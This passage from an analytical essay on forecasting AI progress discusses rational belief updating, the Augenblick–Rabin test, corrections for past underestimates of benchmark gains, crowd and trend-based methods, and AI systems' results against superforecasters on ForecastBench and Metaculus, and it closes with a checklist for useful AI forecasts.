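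A commenter on Carlsmith's essay raised the more general problem that sensible people learning about a slowly changing process can revise their forecasts in the same direction many times. Economists have discussed this pattern in market forecasts of interest rates. In AI, for example, forecasters who start with too low an estimate of the pace of progress, and learn the true pace from noisy results, will underestimate progress for several years in a row. The errors look predictable afterwards, but at the start the forecasters could not have known whether their estimate was too low or too high.

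Carlsmith also warns against using the rule to defend an old number. If someone said 0.1% last year and now thinks 10% is right, she should say 10% and admit that she was wrong, even though under the rule she had at most a 1% chance of ever moving that far.

### The Augenblick and Rabin test

Forecasters can also break the rule by changing their minds back and forth too often. Another commenter on the essay calculated that a forecaster who moves from 20% to 30% and back ten times should have given those swings at most a 0.5% chance beforehand.

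The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a statistical test from this idea. They measure movement by squaring each change in a person's probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If people revise their beliefs rationally, their expected movement equals their expected reduction in uncertainty. The reason is that for a single revision from *p* to *q*,

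movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

and the right-hand side averages zero if *q* averages *p*.

The forecaster who expects to move to 60% or 10% shows how this works.

| Forecast today | Expected movement | Expected reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (follows the rule) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 30% (breaks the rule) | 0.08 | 0 |

If she stays at 30%, she expects to change her mind a lot and be no more certain afterwards.

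Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in their uncertainty justified. Prices on a large sports betting market came much closer to passing the test, with about 5% too much movement, or 1% after the economists removed very small trades.

#### Applying it to AI

To test AI forecasters this way, a researcher would need their probabilities for the same yes-or-no event, with the same definition and deadline, at many different times. Median dates would not be enough. Augenblick and Rabin prove that without information about a forecaster's uncertainty, any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational person. The same problem applies to medians, so Kokotajlo's published medians alone can't show whether he has changed his mind too often.

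The researcher would also need a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% produces an average movement of 0.25 by the time a question resolves, so 12 such questions would be enough. If she starts at 10%, the average is 0.09, and the researcher would need 34. Even that may be too few for AI, because one new model can change the answers to many questions at once. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for forecasts of the same event moving together in their geopolitical data, but a study of AI would also need to allow for different questions moving together.

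Even with enough data, the test is poor at detecting steady movement in one direction. In one simulation, people started at 60% when they should have started at 50%. With 100 questions, the test detected the error only 6% of the time, barely above its false alarm rate. A simpler test, which checks whether the changes in people's forecasts average zero, detected it 52% of the time with 100 questions and 20% with 30. AI forecasters would therefore do better to start by averaging their own changes, counting rises as positive and falls as negative.

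### Does the record justify a correction?

The case for correcting in advance is that several groups underestimated benchmark scores, and some forecasters did so again after learning of earlier misses. Several models in a row surprised one forecaster at Redwood Research, who gave little weight to the first surprises, because some models are bound to be unusually good, but gave more weight to the next one.

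A run of surprises is stronger evidence that a forecasting method is biased if the surprises are independent. Suppose a forecaster thinks her method is equally likely to be sound, in which case half of results will exceed her median forecast, or to underestimate progress, in which case 80% will. If one result exceeds her median, she should raise the probability that her method underestimates progress from 50% to 62%. If five independent results do, she should raise it to 91%. But if all five exceed it because of one new training method, they provide little more evidence than a single result, and she should stay near 62%.

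Many AI surprises share causes, as the linked benchmark misses in the 2022 tournament probably did. Revised dates can share a cause too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how several prominent people in a small community became much more alarmed within a few weeks, and names METR's report as the most influential new evidence. If ten people moved their dates because of that report, their revisions would be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

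People also remember dramatic misses better than ordinary successes. Forecasters still discuss the 2022 MATH result, but they talk less about the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025, which was almost exactly right. Anyone who estimates the usual error from famous examples will overcorrect.

Revisions have not always continued in the same direction. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier after previously moving them later, and Kokotajlo and colleagues reminded readers that they had promised to update both ways. The size of one revision was also a poor guide to the next, because Lifland and colleagues described their August change as slight but made a large one in November.

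### Which forecasts to shift, and by how much

The evidence for a shift is best for benchmark scores, because many of those forecasts have resolved. Across two benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest and five in the AI Digest survey, the typical median forecast predicted about three quarters of the actual gain. In the 2025 survey, adding a third to every predicted gain to make up the difference would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened those for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. The average error on the four would have risen slightly, from 10.1 points to 10.5. The same adjustment would have made almost no difference to the MATH forecast for 2022, which was too low by nearly 38 points.

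A correction should therefore depend on the forecaster's own record. On average, experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 30% chance to scores at least as high as the actual ones on three related benchmarks, so the results fell around their 70th percentile. Correcting for this as a fixed bias would mean using their 70th percentile as the new median. But three related benchmarks are little more than one observation, so moving about halfway, to the 60th percentile, is easier to defend. This rough adjustment suits forecasters who have underestimated progress before and have not already changed their method. Those whose recent intervals have contained about the right share of results have no reason to shift, and nobody should shift upwards automatically when a score is already near its ceiling.

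For AI revenue, the evidence supports a higher forecast but not a precise correction. If the AI Digest survey's respondents had expected the same growth from the correct starting figure, they would have predicted about $22 billion for 2025. Actual revenue was 1.4 times that. Because this ratio comes from three companies in one exceptional year, it supports raising the top of a forecast range more than it supports multiplying every forecast by 1.4.

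Predictions that AI will replace workers have more often been too early than too late, so forecasters should correct them toward later dates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam wants forecasters to do the same for real research work. In the known cases, some services arrived a few years late and others have not arrived at all, so there is no standard delay to add.

Nobody can yet measure the error in forecasts of AGI, so forecasters have no basis for automatically moving those dates earlier. A forecaster can still correct her own probability for a fixed year in advance. If she is at 20% for 2030, and thinks she is equally likely to be at 35% or 15% a year from now, she should move to 25% today, the average of the two.

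## Which forecasting methods have done best on AI?

Taking the median of many people's forecasts and extending the recent trend have both done well in most comparisons. However, much of the evidence comes from questions about subjects other than AI, and neither method works well when AI progress changes pace.

### Simple rules and group medians

The broadest comparison uses the 38 resolved questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, roughly matching a participant who does better than 84% of the others. There was weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

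Most of these questions were about slower-moving subjects than AI. In Steinhardt's contest and the AI Digest survey, the median forecast beat a no-change rule on all six of these benchmarks:

| Benchmark and deadline | Error of "no change" (points) | Error of the median forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 43.4 | 37.6 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 23.5 | 10.4 |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 47.0 | 20.0 |
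| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 48.1 | 12.6 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 38.7 | 0.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 25.9 | 7.1 |

If the no-change rule started from o3's scores, which some respondents had seen, its errors would fall to about 17 points on FrontierMath and 9 on SWE-bench Verified, still larger than the forecasters' errors. The rule's success in the tournament is therefore a poor guide to how well it predicts AI benchmarks, but the trend rule is harder for forecasters to beat.

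Even good forecasters often improve only slightly on simple statistics. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets, where people bet on future events, beat basic statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. Such small gains can still matter, since the 3% gain on sports was half as large as the gain from knowing how good the two teams were.

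Group forecasts work because individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose each of *N* forecasters has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)

Averaging 100 forecasts reduces the standard deviation of the error from σ to a tenth of σ if the errors are independent, but only to 71% of σ if they have a correlation of 0.5. In the correlated case, adding more people barely helps. If most of a group underestimates AI for the same reason, as the tournament's superforecasters probably did, their median will be too low.

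*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes an early test of crowd forecasting on AI. From December 2018 to December 2019, Metaculus and the AI Index, a yearly report on the field, collected 2,700 predictions on 100 questions. The average Brier score on the questions that had resolved was 0.146, much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But someone who knew only that 18% of the answers would be "yes", and predicted 18% every time, would have scored about the same.

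### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether accurate short-run forecasters shared a view of the distant future, which would be a reason to take that view seriously. It compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of several catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

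Forecasting skill may still be useful over long periods, because luck affects scores on 38 questions enough that it would hide a modest correlation. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

### Extending a trend in test scores

Early statistical work predicted a language model's loss, which is simpler than a benchmark score. Loss is the measure of error that developers train the model to minimise. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that it falls predictably as training uses more data and computing power, with each doubling reducing it by about the same fraction. Sarma and colleagues note that such scaling laws have held over very large increases in computing power, but that the link between loss and general intelligence is unclear.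 A forecaster could predict a model's loss correctly and still not know how many mathematics problems it would solve.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested predictions of benchmark scores themselves. It fitted a curve to the scores of models trained with less computing power and used it to predict how often the model trained with the most would solve the problems. The predictions were reliable if the curve included a model trained with at least about a hundredth of the top model's computing power, with relative errors levelling off at around 10%. The errors were larger when the curve included only models below that threshold.

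Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year, so a hundredfold increase takes about three years. That suggests roughly how far ahead this method can work, even under favourable conditions. The test covered one benchmark and varied only the computing power used in pretraining, the first stage of training, so it could not show what happens when developers invent something like reasoning models.

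Scores can also go out of date even when no new model is released. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) examined 19 open-source models on 12 datasets with questions from known periods. The older the results, the worse they predicted how the same model would do on newer questions.

The most serious problem for extrapolation is a change in the trend itself. Between 2019 and 2025, METR's 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months, but several forecasters now put the doubling time at about four. If four is right, someone who still uses seven will, after *t* months, have a forecast that is too low by a factor of

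2^(*t*/4 − *t*/7)

That is 2.4 after one year, 6 after two and 14 after three. Switching to the newer trend sooner would keep the forecaster from relying on a rate that may no longer apply, but the estimate of the current rate would be noisier because it would be based on fewer measurements.

### AI systems as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench. Half of the score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, and half from "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). At about that time, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to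 match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

Nine months later, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

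The "indistinguishable" results are consistent with equal skill, but also with a small lead for the superforecasters. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, so if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For Google DeepMind's system the p-value was 0.14.

Still, AI systems improved faster than most people expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score in 2028, the median expert in 2030, and the median member of the public in 2033. AI has matched that score but not beaten it, so these forecasts remain open, but the dates look too late.

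#### Metaculus's contests

On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of people and AI systems had entered, but luck could explain much of a single win. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares such results to exhibition matches, even though its author works with an AI forecasting company and has some interest in making them sound impressive.

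Metaculus also runs a stricter contest between teams of ten professional forecasters and ten leading bots. A negative score means the bots did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The latest gap is far too small to show that either team was better. However, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, so the bots did better as a team than their individual rankings would suggest. Selecting the leading bots also mattered, because the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

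Trend extrapolation has done fairly well at predicting when AI would catch up with human forecasters. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extended a similar trend and projected parity in about six months.

#### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in this dispute, but several of its objections are sound. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench dates from a single exercise in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty to compare them. The Institute admits this comparison grows less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

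The comparison may also understate what superforecasters can do, because they worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, and earlier experiments found that teams do better. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October article thought it was unfair to AI, because it set one model against the median of a crowd. The best systems now combine several models, which removes much of that disadvantage.

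Good Judgment also objects that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need little judgment about unusual events. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are disproportionately short-range and about data series, where fast research is a large advantage.

Another objection is that AI systems may just copy the market prices they see. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August had reliably beaten the market price, after allowing for the number of tests, though the superforecasters' median hadn't either.

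Some systems add information that the market price lacks. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 prediction-market questions. The system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than the price alone, which would not happen if the system were only copying the price. Most of the questions were about past events, so the system might have come across the answers while searching. Alur and colleagues built a filter to prevent this, and got similar results in a small test on questions that were still open.

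Good Judgment's best example of humans forecasting better than AI is the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. It says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, while an AI system that the Financial Times tested only matched the market. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters gave a cut a 100% probability, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s. The difference in Brier score on that decision is at most 0.01, so it would take many such cases to establish a lead.

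#### Can AI forecast scientific progress?

These contests mix many subjects, so a system that does well in them may still be poor at forecasting AI. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances in eight disciplines. When asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, no model was right more than 53% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

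All six models also predicted dates that were too late on average, by nine and a half months in GPT-5.4's case. But Wu and colleagues took their questions from advances that researchers had published by March 2026. This excluded advances that took longer, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would tend to look too slow. The main test also left out search and the combining of forecasts, both of which the leading systems use. Web search improved the results in a smaller test but did not remove the weakness.

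### Tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away

Sarma and colleagues propose frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. The organisers would track the accuracy of machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets, then give more weight to the long-range forecasts of whoever did best. The proposal is modelled on a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, which identified people and methods that clearly beat simple baselines.

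Ranking good forecasters would take many questions. Suppose one forecaster's true Brier score is 0.02 better than another's, which was the gap between superforecasters and the best model in October 2025, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. They would have to answer about 400 independent questions for the gap to be twice its standard error. A tournament on AI would need more because its questions are correlated, but it could identify very poor forecasters much sooner.

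The main objection, which Sarma and colleagues raise themselves, is that short-range skill may not carry over to AGI. There is some evidence that skill lasts for most of a year. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. But 300 days is still far shorter than the range of a forecast for 2050.

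Skill at one kind of short-range question may not carry over to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

A tournament could partly test the objection by asking the same people about the same milestones 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. If the best forecasters at six months were only average at 24, there would be little reason to give their AGI dates extra weight. If they were still the best at 24 months, there would be more reason to trust their longer-range forecasts, though this would be far from proof.

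### A checklist for a useful AI forecast

- It specifies the event, the deadline, the judge and the version of any test. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness.
- It gives a probability or a range. Epoch AI could check the calibration of the AI Digest survey only because some respondents had given 80% intervals.
- It starts from the latest figure. LEAP's forecast of AI use at work was too low partly because the panel started from a poor estimate.
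- It states what the recent trend implies and gives a reason for any departure from it. Even the group medians in the 2022 tournament did not beat the trend rule.
- Its range allows for a change of pace, and widens with time. An outdated doubling time makes a time-horizon forecast 2.4 times too low after one year and 14 times too low after three.
- It combines several forecasters with good records. Ten leading bots almost matched Metaculus's professionals, but all 274 together were far behind.
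- It comes with the forecaster's record on similar questions over a similar period. Superforecasters matched the experts across the whole 2022 tournament but did worse on its four main AI outcomes.
- It has a date, and the forecaster revises it when new results appear. Cotra's time-horizon forecast for 2026 looked too low within two months.
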